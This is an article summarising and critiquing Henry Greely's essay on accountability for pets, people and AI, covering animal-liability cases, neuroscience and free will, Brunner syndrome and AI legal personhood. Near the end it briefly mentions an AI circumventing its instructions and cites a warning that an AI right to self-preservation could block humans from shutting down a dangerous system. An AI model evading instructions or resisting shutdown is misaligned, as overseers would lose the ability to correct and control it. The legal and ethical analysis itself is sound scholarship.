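# Henry Greely's essay "Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, CRISPR — and Dogs and Cats"

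## The essay's question and its example of trespassing pets

*Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, CRISPR — and Dogs and Cats* (2018) is an essay by Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, about who should be responsible for harm caused by things that act partly on their own. It covers pets, people, artificial intelligence (AI) and organisms whose DNA scientists have edited with CRISPR. Greely also holds a courtesy appointment in genetics and specializes in the ethical, legal and social implications of new biomedical technologies, according to his Stanford Law School profile, *Henry T. Greely*.

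Greely got the idea for the essay from the breadth of *Future-Proofing Law*, a conference the UC Davis Law Review held on 27 and 28 January 2017 to mark its fiftieth volume. The panels discussed how the law might adapt to synthetic biology, AI and other new technologies. Greely wrote a brief version for a UCLA conference on 3 and 4 March about agency, autonomy and accountability in AI and neuroscience, and the UC Davis Law Review published the full essay in June 2018.

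### The hypothesis

Lawyers tend to use "liability" to mean paying damages and "responsibility" to mean criminal responsibility. Greely chose the word "accountability" to cover both, as well as moral blame.

His hypothesis concerns the predictability and controllability of an "entity", his neutral word for a human, any other living thing or a machine. Predictability is how far someone can in practice foretell what the entity will do, and controllability is how far someone else can determine what it does. He suggests that the more predictable and controllable an entity is, the less accountable it is and the more accountable its "creator" is, meaning whoever brings it into being. The danger the entity poses may then modify the result. He puts all this forward very tentatively, as "the thought that teases me".

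Greely argues that if an entity's behaviour is completely predictable, its creator, if it has one, should be accountable for the damage it does, not the entity itself. If its behaviour is completely controllable, the controller should be accountable. If nobody can fully predict or control much of what an entity does, the entity itself should be accountable, though its creator or controller may still be partly to blame. Greely is unsure how to treat random behaviour. He takes complete predictability or control as a sign that an entity lacks free will, but denies that accountability depends on free will.

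Greely calls the essay, in some respects, a prediction of how American legal culture will want to react, or perhaps of how it logically should react given the beliefs he attributes to it. A series of court decisions going the other way would count against the claim about how it will want to react, but a defender of the claim about how it should react could reply that the courts were being inconsistent. Greely does not recommend the scheme as policy or derive it from a moral theory, and he barely considers what would happen if a legal system adopted it. He adds that he has taught neither torts (the law of civil wrongs) nor criminal law, and that others may already have tried his idea and found it inadequate.

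### Liability for animals

Greely took the example of trespassing pets from a classroom joke. In more than thirty years of teaching property law, he had told first-year students that owners are generally liable for their trespassing dogs but, in some jurisdictions, not for their trespassing cats. He made the remark to set up a line about cats owning their masters, and his only authority for it was a note in a casebook. For the essay, he had his research assistant check whether the claim about liability was true.

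The answer depends on which standard of liability applies. Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm even after taking reasonable care. The Supreme Court of Arkansas, in *Van Houten v. Pritchard* (1994), illustrated strict liability with an owner who knows that his dog is vicious, locks it in a steel cage and takes extreme care to keep it there. If the dog escapes anyway and attacks a passer-by, the owner is liable. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. It does not apply to pets, because an animal cannot commit a legal wrong.

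Under judge-made common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they already knew it had a vicious propensity. Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for Animals*, explains that courts conclusively presume that the keeper of a wild animal knew of the danger, whereas the victim of a domestic animal has to prove the owner's knowledge. Courts classify animals by kind, so zebras count as wild and camels as domestic. Ireland's Law Reform Commission notes that a separate strict liability rule for straying livestock covers most domestic animals but not cats and dogs. An owner who is not strictly liable may still be liable in negligence.

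The rule about known propensities is the source of the saying that every dog gets one free bite. In the 1926 newspaper article *Cave Canem*, the columnist G.B.U. traced it to the Mosaic law on oxen, under which the owner of an ox that gored a man to death went free unless people had already warned him that it habitually gored. The saying slightly misstates modern law. The Supreme Court of Arkansas has held that a victim need not show an earlier bite, only that the owner had notice of the animal's tendency to injure people.

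Greely's main English authority on cats is *Buckle v. Holmes* (1926). George Buckle, a pigeon racer in Leeds, sued his neighbour for £8, the value of thirteen homing pigeons and two bantams that he said the neighbour's cat had killed. *Problem of the Cat* (1926), in the Star (Christchurch), reported that when Buckle asked for leave to appeal, Lord Justice Scrutton observed that the country had managed "quite comfortably since the Norman Conquest without deciding the status of the cat". Buckle got leave but lost the appeal, in which the Court of Appeal applied to cats the rule it already applied to dogs. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Caine Fur Farms Limited v. Kokolsky* (1963), quoted Lord Justice Bankes's reasons for that rule, which were that a straying dog seldom does substantial damage, that its owner cannot ordinarily keep it shut up, and that the general interest of the country requires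 that people keep dogs and allow them reasonable liberty.

A student named Edward Boyne wrote a three-and-a-half-page comment on *Buckle* for the *Cornell Law Quarterly* of 1927–28, which Greely suspects may be the only scholarly work on the subject. Boyne listed five reasons for the immunity:

- Cats are difficult to restrain.
- They normally do little damage.
- By common custom, people let them roam.
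- Taking someone else's cat did not count as larceny (a point that statutes had since changed).
- Cats have a "natural kindness and docility", which Boyne rather doubted.

American case law already contained most of this. In *Bischoff v. Cheney* (1914), a case about a large Angora that bit a neighbour, the Supreme Court of Connecticut had relied on the cat's kindly disposition, the practical impossibility of confining it, the rarity of damage and the freedom to roam that everyone allows it. Boyne disliked the immunity and expected courts or legislatures to end it soon. Greely reports that in the United States they have not clearly done so.

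Greely narrows the five reasons to two. The first is that cats are harder to control than dogs, since leashing or muzzling a cat is implausible and keeping one indoors can be very difficult. The second is that people consider cats unlikely to do substantial harm. Neither reason involves predictability, which he names alongside control in his hypothesis.

His leading American case is *Van Houten*. Peter Van Houten had owned his tomcat for three years without any sign that it would bite. In March 1992 the cat got into Rick Pritchard's garage, urinated there, and bit Pritchard's finger as he tried to take it outside. Pritchard had four operations, now has a plastic finger joint, and spent more than $39,000 on treatment. The trial judge threw out his strict-liability claim because he had not shown that Van Houten knew of any dangerous propensity, but the jury found negligence and awarded him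 $80,000. The Supreme Court of Arkansas reversed because there could be no negligence without a duty. It held that an owner has no duty to control a domestic animal that is unlikely to do harm at large, unless the animal has shown a propensity toward violence or an ordinance or statute requires control.

Justice Steele Hays dissented, joined by the chief justice. The majority had judged the risk by the kind of animal and its record. In the dissenters' view, an owner must use ordinary care, and what that requires depends on the circumstances, including what the owner knows. Van Houten had agreed that tomcats "get a little hostile sometimes" in the mating cycle, and he knew that the Pritchards had a female cat that came and went through the garage. He still left his cat outside for the weekend without food or water. The subdivision's rules also required a leash on every household pet outdoors,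 which seems to conflict with the idea that nobody can be expected to leash a cat.

Courts since then have mostly sided with cat owners. Greely cites *Jackson v. Mateus* (2003), in which the court listed eleven cases to support its finding that no other jurisdiction had recognised a duty to restrain or muzzle a cat with no history of causing harm. But *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015) may leave room for Hays's approach. In that case, the Washington State Court of Appeals quoted an official comment suggesting that courts might in future consider whether "particular genders" of a species are unusually dangerous, and tomcats in season would be an obvious group to consider.

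That comment comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. On roaming pets Greely cites the previous edition, the Second, and does not mention section 21 of the Third, which covers intruding animals. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's handout *Strict Liability*, that section makes owners strictly liable for physical harm caused by the intrusion of "livestock or other animals, except for dogs and cats". It treats dogs and cats alike, so the essay's opening contrast between the liable dog owner and the excused cat owner comes mainly from leash laws and cattle-protection statutes, as Greely says in a footnote. In Arkansas, for instance, breach of a leash law is some evidence of negligence. Minnesota has a strict-liability statute for dog attacks, and Passe (2014), in *Resisting Putting the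 Cat in the Bag*, argued against extending it to cats. Greely's two reasons may well explain why legislators singled out dogs, but the common law itself does not draw that distinction.

### How well the hypothesis fits the animals

Greely applies his two reasons to people and machines without going back to test the full hypothesis on the animals. The animals are a partial test at best, because an owner did not create the cat, so the cases are more relevant to the accountability of controllers than to that of creators.

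Livestock owners pay for the damage their animals do, which fits the idea that liability depends on whether an animal's behaviour is predictable and controllable. Cattle rove and trample crops, as the Supreme Court of Connecticut remarked, and a sound fence will usually stop them. The known-propensity rule fits too, since an owner who has learned that a particular dog bites can foresee that it may bite again.

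The Canadian mink case supports the hypothesis in a less obvious way, because the dog's owners could have predicted the harm even though nothing in the dog's history pointed to it. In May 1959 a retriever from one mink farm near Edmonton got over the fence of the farm next door during the whelping season, when frightened females tend to destroy their young. Sixty-seven kits and two adults died. The dog had never shown an inclination to disturb mink or jump high fences, and its owners argued that they could not be liable without knowing of such a propensity. The Supreme Court of Canada held them liable in negligence because they were mink farmers who knew about the neighbouring farm and should have known what a strange dog would do to its animals at that time of year. A local by-law also forbade them to let the dog run loose.

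Predictability gives the wrong answer when cats kill birds. Nothing a cat does is more predictable than hunting them. In a pigeon case reported by The Spectator (1913), a Scottish judge said that every standard of feline conduct recognises that a cat will kill a bird when it gets the chance, and that a community that sanctions cats does so "in full knowledge of feline nature". He excused the owner for that reason. According to the headnote to *Buckle*, reproduced in Alexi's *The Case of Cats and Cats*, an owner is likewise not liable for mischief a cat does in following "the common instincts of its kind". The Illinois Courts state a similar general rule, requiring an "uncommon" propensity for strict liability. If predictability always made owners more accountable, a cat's ordinary hunting should count against its owner at least as much as a rare vice does. A defender of the hypothesis could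 answer that cats are predictable but hard to control, and that control matters more here. That may be right, but Greely gives no rule for cases in which predictability and control support opposite conclusions.

The tiger is a harder case. It is difficult to predict and control, so on those two properties alone its keeper should be less accountable than the owner of a cow. Yet the keeper is strictly liable. Greely knows the rule, and mentions tiger owners when he discusses dangerous children. His hypothesis also allows for danger, but he says only that it might "perhaps" modify the result, and with the tiger it reverses it. The first two factors can't be rescued by saying that a tiger in a good cage is under control, because the keeper is liable even when the tiger gets out through no fault of the keeper's. Nor can they be rescued by saying that the keeper controlled the decision to have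 a tiger, because that argument would make cat owners just as accountable for choosing to have cats.

The Third Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities counts even more directly against the hypothesis. Under section 20, as the Lewis & Clark Law School handout prints it, strict liability requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Imperfect control is therefore one of the conditions for liability. The section also requires that the activity not be "one of common usage". This condition resembles the third reason on Boyne's list, the custom of letting cats roam, which Greely dropped. Custom and usefulness probably do more to protect pet owners than he allows. Lord Justice Bankes, for example, thought the country needed dogs. Three factors may not be enough to account for all these rules.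 Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, asks whether they have any principled basis, and quotes the Restatement's concession that tort law contains no single rule of strict liability, only a range of specific doctrines.

According to the hypothesis, an entity's own accountability rises as that of its creator or controller falls. A cat has no money and nobody can sue it, so when a court excuses the owner, the injured neighbour bears the loss. Greely does not raise this in his discussion of pets, although he later proposes that an AI should have assets or insurance to meet claims against it. Pritchard lost his $80,000 verdict and was left with the medical bills. In the Leeds case, the lower courts told Buckle that it was up to him to keep his birds away from cats. That advice is practical for someone with a pigeon loft, but less useful to a man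 who finds a tomcat in his garage. G.B.U., in an account that names no one but matches Buckle's case, adds that the cat's owner had it killed once he was satisfied that it was to blame, but declined to pay for the pigeons.

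## Predictability and control as tests of human accountability

A person, unlike a cat, can pay damages or go to prison, so Greely asks when people who do harm should not be held accountable. He had reluctantly addressed part of this question in an earlier book chapter on neuroscience and criminal responsibility. There he argued that the law does, or should, excuse a person who "can't help himself", if firm medical or scientific evidence shows that this particular person could not have acted otherwise. His examples included Tourette's syndrome, frontotemporal dementia and a probably unique case of a "pedophile tumor". He expected such cases to remain rare.

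In the essay, Greely would now excuse a person whose behaviour is either perfectly predictable or perfectly controlled. Behaviour caused by a disease could meet either condition, but he prefers to speak of predictability because he then does not have to decide when a disease is part of the person who has it.

### Greely's rules for people

Greely does not hold people accountable for behaviour that is perfectly predictable. Whoever made the behaviour predictable might be accountable, but in many cases nobody will be. His most useful example is a person in a locked-in state, who may be fully conscious and mentally unimpaired but has no means of expression. This person will predictably fail to raise the alarm if a fire breaks out, and nobody would blame them, but the plainer reason is that they cannot raise it. Greely admits a similar problem with people who are asleep or in a coma, since their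 lack of consciousness already excuses them. Healthy people are perfectly predictable only in a few bodily necessities, such as taking another breath or eventually falling asleep.

Greely holds that someone who completely controls another person's behaviour is accountable for it, alone or jointly, and that the person under control is not, except perhaps if they put themselves in that position. He has trouble finding real cases. Neuroscientists have made monkeys move their arms in specific ways by stimulating their brains through electrodes, and he presumes that nobody would blame a person for damage done under the same treatment. Hypnosis would be another example if it worked as it does in films, but the scientific consensus is that it cannot force people to act strongly against their values. He does cite an 1895 Kansas case whose outcome fits his rule, although the science behind it was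 doubtful. The killer was acquitted on the ground that he had acted under hypnosis, and the alleged hypnotist was convicted of murder.

Greely also counts duress as control. His examples are a person whom someone stronger physically forces to push a button, and a parent who obeys an illegal order because their children would otherwise die immediately. Only the first is a case of complete control. The parent makes a choice, which is excused because hardly anyone could fairly demand a different one.

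Some patients who receive drugs or deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease suddenly develop gambling addictions, hypersexuality or compulsive shopping. The treatment seems to have "made them" do it, as Greely puts it, but nobody can yet predict who will react this way or how strongly. These patients would therefore have to rely on the control rule, which fits them badly. A compulsive gambler still decides where and how much to bet, and the supposed controller is a drug or an electrode, which cannot be held accountable. Greely does not say whether the doctor or the manufacturer should be held accountable instead.

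Greely considers random behaviour separately, imagining a woman who flips a coin every minute to decide whether to turn left or right. She is accountable for where she ends up if she chose this procedure herself, but if somebody forced it on her, that person is accountable instead. Greely can think of no plausible real example, except perhaps in a deeply disordered mind.

Under Greely's last rule, the "creator" of an unusually dangerous person might be strictly liable for the harm that person does, much as the keeper of a tiger is. Greely raises this only as a possibility, using the genetic condition Brunner syndrome as his example. He concedes that his arguments about predictability and control have minimal practical implications for people today.

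### Determinism and the actual ability to predict

The predictability rule matters to Greely mainly because it offers a way out of an argument that neuroscientists can easily make:

1. The physical brain wholly creates the mind.
2. The state of the brain at any moment depends entirely on its earlier state and the inputs it has received since.
3. Therefore the mind is completely determined.

Greely cannot see how determinism could be false, and he is not convinced by compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful computer, given all the relevant data since the Big Bang, might be able to predict his next sentence. If being predictable in principle excused people, nobody would be accountable for anything.

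Greely replies that people should be excused only if someone can actually predict what they will do, with high or perhaps perfect certainty. Nobody can predict ordinary adults that well, so they remain accountable. He calls this "free will (or accountability) by uncertainty" and finds it at least somewhat satisfying.

If being predictable excuses a person, accountability depends on how good other people's instruments are. Two people could commit the same crime for the same reasons, and only the one whose brain a future laboratory had modelled would go free. That is hard to defend as a moral principle. But Greely is predicting how Americans will want to react, so it also matters whether people do excuse someone whose behaviour is perfectly predictable.

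The philosopher Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested a very similar idea in an experiment described in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024). Undergraduates read about a supercomputer that predicts the future with complete accuracy. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Of the students who read this version, 83% judged him blameworthy. In another version he saves a child, and 88% thought he deserved praise. Critics pointed out that the story might be testing reactions to predictability and not to determinism. That makes it a better test for Greely's purposes, and the result goes against him. However, most of the students thought the scenario impossible, and answered only after the researchers asked them to imagine it anyway.

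People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a second study that Inarimori and colleagues describe, 86% of participants said that nobody in a fully deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible. When other participants read about a man in that universe who burns his family to death to be with his secretary, 72% held him fully responsible. Courts judge particular defendants, so the second result probably better predicts what they would do.

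### Rationality or free will

The psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen thought neuroscience would eventually change such reactions. Their main opponent was Stephen Morse, a law professor and psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Greely believes Morse has largely won the argument among law professors, but is less sure about judges and practising lawyers.

Morse argues that criminal responsibility depends on whether people can act for reasons, not on whether they have free will. In *Actions Speak Louder than Images*, he defines the "fundamental psycholegal error" as the belief that someone is not responsible for an action once science has found its cause. Every action has causes in the brain, so a cause excuses the person only if it sufficiently impairs their rationality.

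Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, agree that this is what the law says, but argue that people care about something else, namely whether a crime was "really him" or his brain, genes or upbringing. In their example, a team of scientists selects all of Mr Puppet's genes and scripts every significant event in his life so that he will turn to crime, and he commits a murder during a drug deal. The lead scientist testifies that such plans succeed with 95% of the people he designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so the law would hold him fully responsible, but that seems unfair. Greene and Cohen then argue that everybody's genes and environment are equally beyond their control, and that it makes no difference whether someone planned them. They predict that as neuroscience shows how choices are made, people will give up the idea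 that criminals deserve to suffer. Punishment would then serve only to prevent future harm.

Mr Puppet comes closer to being completely controlled than any of Greely's real examples. On Greely's approach, Mr Puppet might also seem different from an ordinary defendant because someone else can be blamed. Greene and Cohen dismiss the scientists' intentions as irrelevant, but those intentions may account for much of the sympathy for Mr Puppet. The 5% failure rate is a problem for Greely, however, because he does not say how much less than perfect control would still excuse someone.

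Morse, in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability*, replies that if determinism excuses anyone, it excuses everyone, so it cannot explain why courts excuse some defendants and convict others. He accepts that the physical world produces every human action, but thinks that anyone who wants to abandon responsibility for that reason must overcome common sense and centuries of practice. He adds that if mental states played no part in behaviour, nobody would have a reason to adopt Greene and Cohen's reforms.

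Morse's example of a man who shoots someone he sincerely believes to be the devil also poses a problem for Greely. Morse would excuse the man because his disordered mind left him unable to recognise his mistake. Yet nobody predicted the shooting and no other person controlled it, so Greely's rules seem to leave him accountable. Greely could say that the illness controlled the man, but he would then have to explain why a delusion counts as control when jealousy or greed does not. The natural explanation is that the delusion destroyed the man's ability to reason. Excusing him need not mean releasing him, since the law, as Morse (2016) notes in *Neuroscience and the Future of Personhood and Responsibility*, may detain or treat people whose impaired rationality makes them dangerous through no fault of their own.

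Experiments give only mixed support to the prediction that neuroscience will soften people's views. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes toward Young Offenders?* (2017) describes a study in which participants read a short neurobiological text that rejected free will. They recommended a sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death that was half as long as the one a control group recommended. A later series of similar studies found no effect on blame or punishment.

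Neuroscience is common in the courts. The legal scholar Deborah Denno (2025) has collected more than 9,000 American criminal cases from 1900 to 2022 that involved neuroscientific evidence, which she defines broadly. Defence lawyers introduced most of it. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), written for judges, says that since 2008 a steadily growing number of lawyers have tried to use brain evidence on questions of criminal responsibility, including insanity and sentencing.

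Neuroscientific evidence succeeds less often than one might expect from these numbers. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Our brains on trial* (2019) describes a count of more than 2,800 judicial opinions from 2005 to 2015, in which about 20% of the defendants who presented such evidence got some favourable result, which could be as minor as more time to file paperwork. *The United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, neuroscience, and criminal legal capacity* (2023) says that judges have generally used the evidence to reduce sentences but may also use it to increase them. In a paper for a January 2025 panel, Denno wrote that it can bring leniency in some cases and harsher punishment in others. One reason, according to Morse, is that a mental disorder can make a defendant look more dangerous as well as less blameworthy.

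This shows that in practice brain evidence mostly affects how much punishment someone gets. Greely's rules for people concern complete predictability and complete control, so they are little help to a judge choosing between eight years and ten. Judges have not necessarily abandoned Morse's view, though, because a brain scan can also be evidence of impaired rationality.

### Predictable habits

Greely thinks he has brushed his teeth shortly after waking every day for at least fifty years. Anyone who had watched him could predict he would do it tomorrow. He asks whether this predictability would excuse him if brushing his teeth one morning led to some foreseeable harm. He says it probably should not and that, if so, perfect predictability "may not have much bite" with humans.

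The objection behind this example is that people can be predictable because of what they choose. A friend who always keeps her promises is highly predictable, and people give her credit for it. A burglar who breaks into a house every Friday is no less guilty for being predictable.

Greely answers in a footnote. A long habit might affect accountability a little, perhaps by entitling him to a clearer warning that this time the behaviour was dangerous. But he "knows" from his own experience that he could change it, so it does not qualify as perfectly predictable. This answer considerably weakens predictability as a test, because predictability was supposed to be evidence that a person lacks control, and here his sense of having control overrides that evidence. His reliance on that sense is also odd, since he thinks determinism is probably true, in which case the feeling of freedom could mislead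 him.

Morse explains the difference better. He writes that even habitual gestures and verbal tics are responsive to reason, because people can deliberately bring them under control. Greely would stop brushing his teeth if he were told that someone had poisoned his toothpaste, but if he were told that his next breath would cause harm, he would soon breathe anyway. Greely could therefore repair his rule by excusing only behaviour that stays predictable when the person has a strong reason to act differently. That version gives sensible results, but whether someone is excused would then depend mostly on how they respond to reasons.

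### Children and their parents

Greely observes that people become more accountable as they grow up. Children below a certain age have no criminal liability, older children answer to the juvenile system, many jurisdictions can try teenagers either as juveniles or as adults, and full adult liability usually begins at eighteen. He accepts that growing rationality and self-control help to explain this. Babies are also predictable and almost entirely harmless, and their parents control much of what they do. Greely suggests that accountability may grow partly because people become less predictable, harder to control and more able to do harm.

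Rationality explains a child's own accountability better than predictability and control do. A two-year-old who has just learned to open doors is hard to predict and control, but nobody holds a toddler responsible for running into the road. Greely describes teenagers as unpredictable, uncontrollable and often apparently random, and jokes that they are worse than adults. His hypothesis implies that a fifteen-year-old should be at least as accountable as a settled adult of forty, but the law generally treats the fifteen-year-old more leniently.

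The debate over punishing adolescents also depended on their ability to reason. Greene and Cohen discuss a 2003 article by Laurence Steinberg and Elizabeth Scott, experts on adolescent psychology and juvenile law, who argued that adolescents are not rational enough to be fully responsible and should not face the death penalty. Greene and Cohen thought the main argument was sound but didn't need the brain science, because the direct way to find out whether teenagers can behave rationally is to study their behavior.

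Control explains parents' liability better than predictability does. Under Anglo-American common law, parents are not automatically liable for their children's wrongs, but they may be liable for negligent supervision. This liability shrinks as the child grows up, because a parent can supervise a toddler much more closely than a seventeen-year-old. Statutes and, in limited circumstances, vicarious liability can make parents liable for more. But if control alone made parents accountable, they would be liable for nearly everything a small child does, and the common law usually requires fault.

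### Brunner syndrome

Greely thinks it would be harsh, and bad for the survival of the species, to treat having children in general as an ultra-hazardous activity, which would bring strict liability. He asks instead about parents who knowingly have an exceptionally dangerous child. His example is a mutation, discovered in a Dutch family, that disables the gene for monoamine oxidase A (MAO-A), an enzyme that helps to break down chemical messengers in the brain. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the condition mainly affects boys, who have no second copy. Affected men in the family had mild intellectual disability and were often aggressive, with behaviour that included arson and attempted rape. Greely describes the syndrome as the apparently inevitable result of the mutation. He asks, without answering, whether the parent of such a boy is like the owner of a tiger or a dog known to bite, and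 whether parents who selected an embryo with the mutation, or edited it into a child's DNA, would be strictly liable. He adds that systematic mistreatment might also produce a very dangerous person, and leaves open how accountable those responsible would be.

Current genetics supports the link between Brunner syndrome and aggression but not the idea that violence is inevitable. *Genotype-Driven Diagnosis Enables Targeted Pharmacological Treatment in Brunner Syndrome* (Gravagno, Bellini and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published cases and adds a new one. Its table lists 23 affected males, 14 of them from the Dutch family. All the earlier reports mention aggression, but only the Dutch one mentions arson or attempted rape, and the table describes that family's behaviour as "stress-induced". The new patient, a 24-year-old man, has an intellectual disability, phobias and night terrors, but no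 history of overt aggression or impulsiveness. His mutation disrupts the gene, but his biochemical tests were normal, so he may have a milder form of the condition.

Published cases probably exaggerate the danger, because doctors look for the mutation in people who already have symptoms. Some patients are still at risk of doing harm. Falcão, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Brunner Syndrome*, describe a man with suicidal and homicidal thoughts. Treatment may help. Gravagno and colleagues report that antidepressants and a change of diet reduced behavioural symptoms in one family. Upbringing may matter too. *A possible novel adult-onset, progressive MAO-A hypofunction* (2026) describes a patient with a related but less severe enzyme problem and no history of violent crime, and suggests that a childhood free of violence could explain this.

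This makes dangerous animals a poor comparison. A dog known to bite has a record of behavior, which an embryo lacks. A couple of dozen patients are also too few to justify presuming that every boy with a faulty MAO-A gene is dangerous, as the law presumes every tiger is. Parents who deliberately chose the mutation or mistreated a child would be at fault in the ordinary way, so a court could blame them without strict liability.

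The same evidence weakens the excuse for the sons. In his earlier chapter, Greely listed Brunner syndrome among the conditions that might show that a person could not help himself, but he required evidence about the particular person. If some men with the mutation are not violent, a diagnosis alone cannot show that one of them had no choice when he set a fire.

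## Holding an artificial intelligence accountable in its own right

According to Greely, many machines but very few people behave in a perfectly predictable or perfectly controlled way. He defines a robot as any programmable machine that can work at least partly without close, moment-to-moment human control. His examples include a self-driving car, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a microwave oven that runs for sixty seconds and switches itself off. He treats artificial intelligence as an attribute that a robot may or may not have. It need not be confined to one machine, because an AI in the cloud can run on many computers at once.

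### From the microwave oven to the independent contractor

A working microwave does exactly what it is set to do, so Greely holds only people accountable for it. The manufacturer or whoever wrote its software is liable for its faults under product liability, and a user who runs it for too long is liable for the resulting damage. Greely calls the user's liability vicarious, which is odd, because a microwave, like a cat, cannot commit a legal wrong, and the user is liable for their own carelessness.

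Greely's answer changes when an AI controls the machine and behaves in ways people cannot predict. He suggests that such an AI may be more like an independent contractor than an employee. People who hire independent contractors are generally not vicariously liable for physical harm the contractors wrongfully cause. He therefore thinks it may make more sense to treat the AI as responsible, as the law treats competent adults, while leaving its creators partly accountable. He asks himself whether he is really proposing this and answers, "I think so," which goes further than the prediction he set out to make.

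Comparing an AI developer to a homeowner who hires a roofer understates the developer's responsibility. The homeowner did not train the roofer, but the developer chooses how to train its model and when to release it. The roofer also has savings and a reputation to lose, whereas the model owns nothing unless the law arranges for it to.

Greely does not claim that his conclusions are original. After drafting this part of the essay, he learned from Ryan Calo, a scholar of robot law, that most and quite possibly all of them had already been published. In 1981 the Israeli political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig listed seven legal models for AI: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children, agency and personhood. He left the choice among them to future generations. Greely's research assistant summarised thirty-two articles and books on the subject, several of which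 anticipate parts of his scheme. For example, Curtis Karnow discussed compulsory insurance in 1996, and Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that certified AI should face a milder form of liability than uncertified AI.

### Corporations and ships as defendants

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights, legal duties or both, and Greely wants it for AI mainly to impose duties. His first model is the corporation, an artificial person that can be liable in civil and criminal law. It has assets to pay damages and fines, and a court can enforce an injunction against it by threatening further fines or, in some cases, by imprisoning the people in charge.

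The second model is the in rem action, a lawsuit against a thing instead of its owner, as in *United States v. One 1980 Rolls Royce*. The closest parallel to AI is in maritime law. If a ship is involved in a maritime wrong or breach of contract, the injured party may have a claim against the ship itself, and a federal court can seize and sell it to pay the judgment. Courts have sometimes used this power creatively to help people with good claims against owners who were hard to sue or collect from. People with claims involving an AI would face much the same difficulty if its developer were bankrupt, abroad or unknown.

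Seizing a ship works because the ship is valuable, is in one place and earns its owner nothing while the court holds it. Seizing an AI might achieve much less if its developer has another copy. A robot would be easier to impound, but Greely leans slightly toward holding the AI accountable rather than the machine it controls. The victim would then depend on whatever money the law has required someone to set aside.

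Greely proposes that the law could require an AI to have insurance or other assets "sufficient to discharge its plausible debts" before anyone may use it. States already do something similar with cars, although the insurance technically belongs to the registered owner. An AI's fund would also belong, in substance, to a person or company, since one of them has to pay the premiums. In practice, making the AI accountable means that people pay for its harms in advance, up to a limit.

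Greely also suggests that injunctions might be easier to enforce against an AI than against a corporation, because a programmer could make the AI comply with the court's order. This assumes that programmers have a good deal of control over the AI, but their lack of control was part of the reason for holding the AI itself accountable. If an AI circumvents its instructions, the court would have to order the developer to retrain it or switch it off. He even imagines punishing an AI by putting it in a situation it finds unpleasant, if it turns out to have that capacity.

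Greely models the developer's own liability on that of hospitals. Most doctors on an American hospital's medical staff are independent contractors, so the hospital is not vicariously liable for their mistakes, but it is liable for its own negligence if it admits a careless doctor to the staff or lets one stay. By the same reasoning, a developer would be liable for releasing an AI that it should have known was unsafe, or for leaving it in use after warning signs. Greely prefers this to strict product liability, particularly where victims can sue the AI and collect. He makes an exception for some sensitive or dangerous uses that he does not specify, in which the developer could be strictly liable, and likens the distinction to that between dogs and cats.

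### Who pays when the cover runs out

Suppose that an AI runs the machinery in a warehouse and has the $1 million of insurance that the law requires. It starts a fire that does $5 million of damage to the neighbours' property. A court finds the AI liable and its insurer pays the full $1 million. Who bears the other $4 million depends on the rule for the developer:

| Rule for the developer | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Neighbours bear |
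|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer took reasonable care | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Negligence, and the developer was careless | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |

The figures assume that the developer can pay and that nobody else is at fault. If a strictly liable developer has only $1.5 million, the neighbours still lose $2.5 million. In the first row, they recover a fifth of their loss but are otherwise left much like the cat owner's unpaid neighbour. Recovery in the second row is also less certain than it looks, because the neighbours have to prove that the developer was careless, which could mean hiring experts to examine a system that its own makers do not fully understand.

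It is uncertain whether the neighbours would get even the first million, because Greely does not say whether an AI would be liable for all the harm it causes or only when it falls below some standard of care. In the second case, the neighbours could prove that the AI started the fire and still get nothing if it had met that standard.

A defender of the scheme can reply that the policy was simply too small. A $5 million warehouse fire is a plausible debt, so by Greely's own test the law should have required $5 million of cover. That would protect the neighbours under any of the three rules. But someone has to estimate the worst plausible loss in advance, and that is hardest for the unpredictable systems Greely designed the scheme for.

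### Personhood as a shield for developers

The worked example shows why critics worry that personhood would protect developers. A company could give each of its models the minimum insurance cover, direct claimants to the model and keep the profits. Companies can already do something similar by placing a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets.

Greely partly answers the shielding objection by keeping the developer liable for its own negligence. A legislature could go further and also make the developer strictly liable, so that the AI's fund would add to the victims' protection. The objection therefore counts only against AI personhood without strict developer liability. But combining the two would make personhood nearly redundant, because a law requiring the developer to insure its model would provide the same $1 million without creating a new kind of person. Suing the AI itself would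 mainly help when no solvent developer can be found.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. A society could give an AI only those that solve a practical problem, such as giving a court someone to sanction, without first deciding whether the AI is conscious. Greely's example of a ship fits this view, since nobody supposes that a ship has feelings.

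Bengio and Elmoznino (2025) warn in *Illusions of AI Consciousness* that if people come to believe AI systems are conscious, they may grant them rights, and that a right to self-preservation could prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous system. Greely's proposal does not require a right to self-preservation. But an AI that pays damages must hold property in some form, and an AI that is a defendant needs someone to speak for it in court, so even a legal person created to bear duties would acquire a few rights. Whether an AI might deserve protection because it is sentient is a separate question.

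### The reward for unpredictability

If unpredictability makes a creator less accountable, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less, or by building systems that nobody understands.

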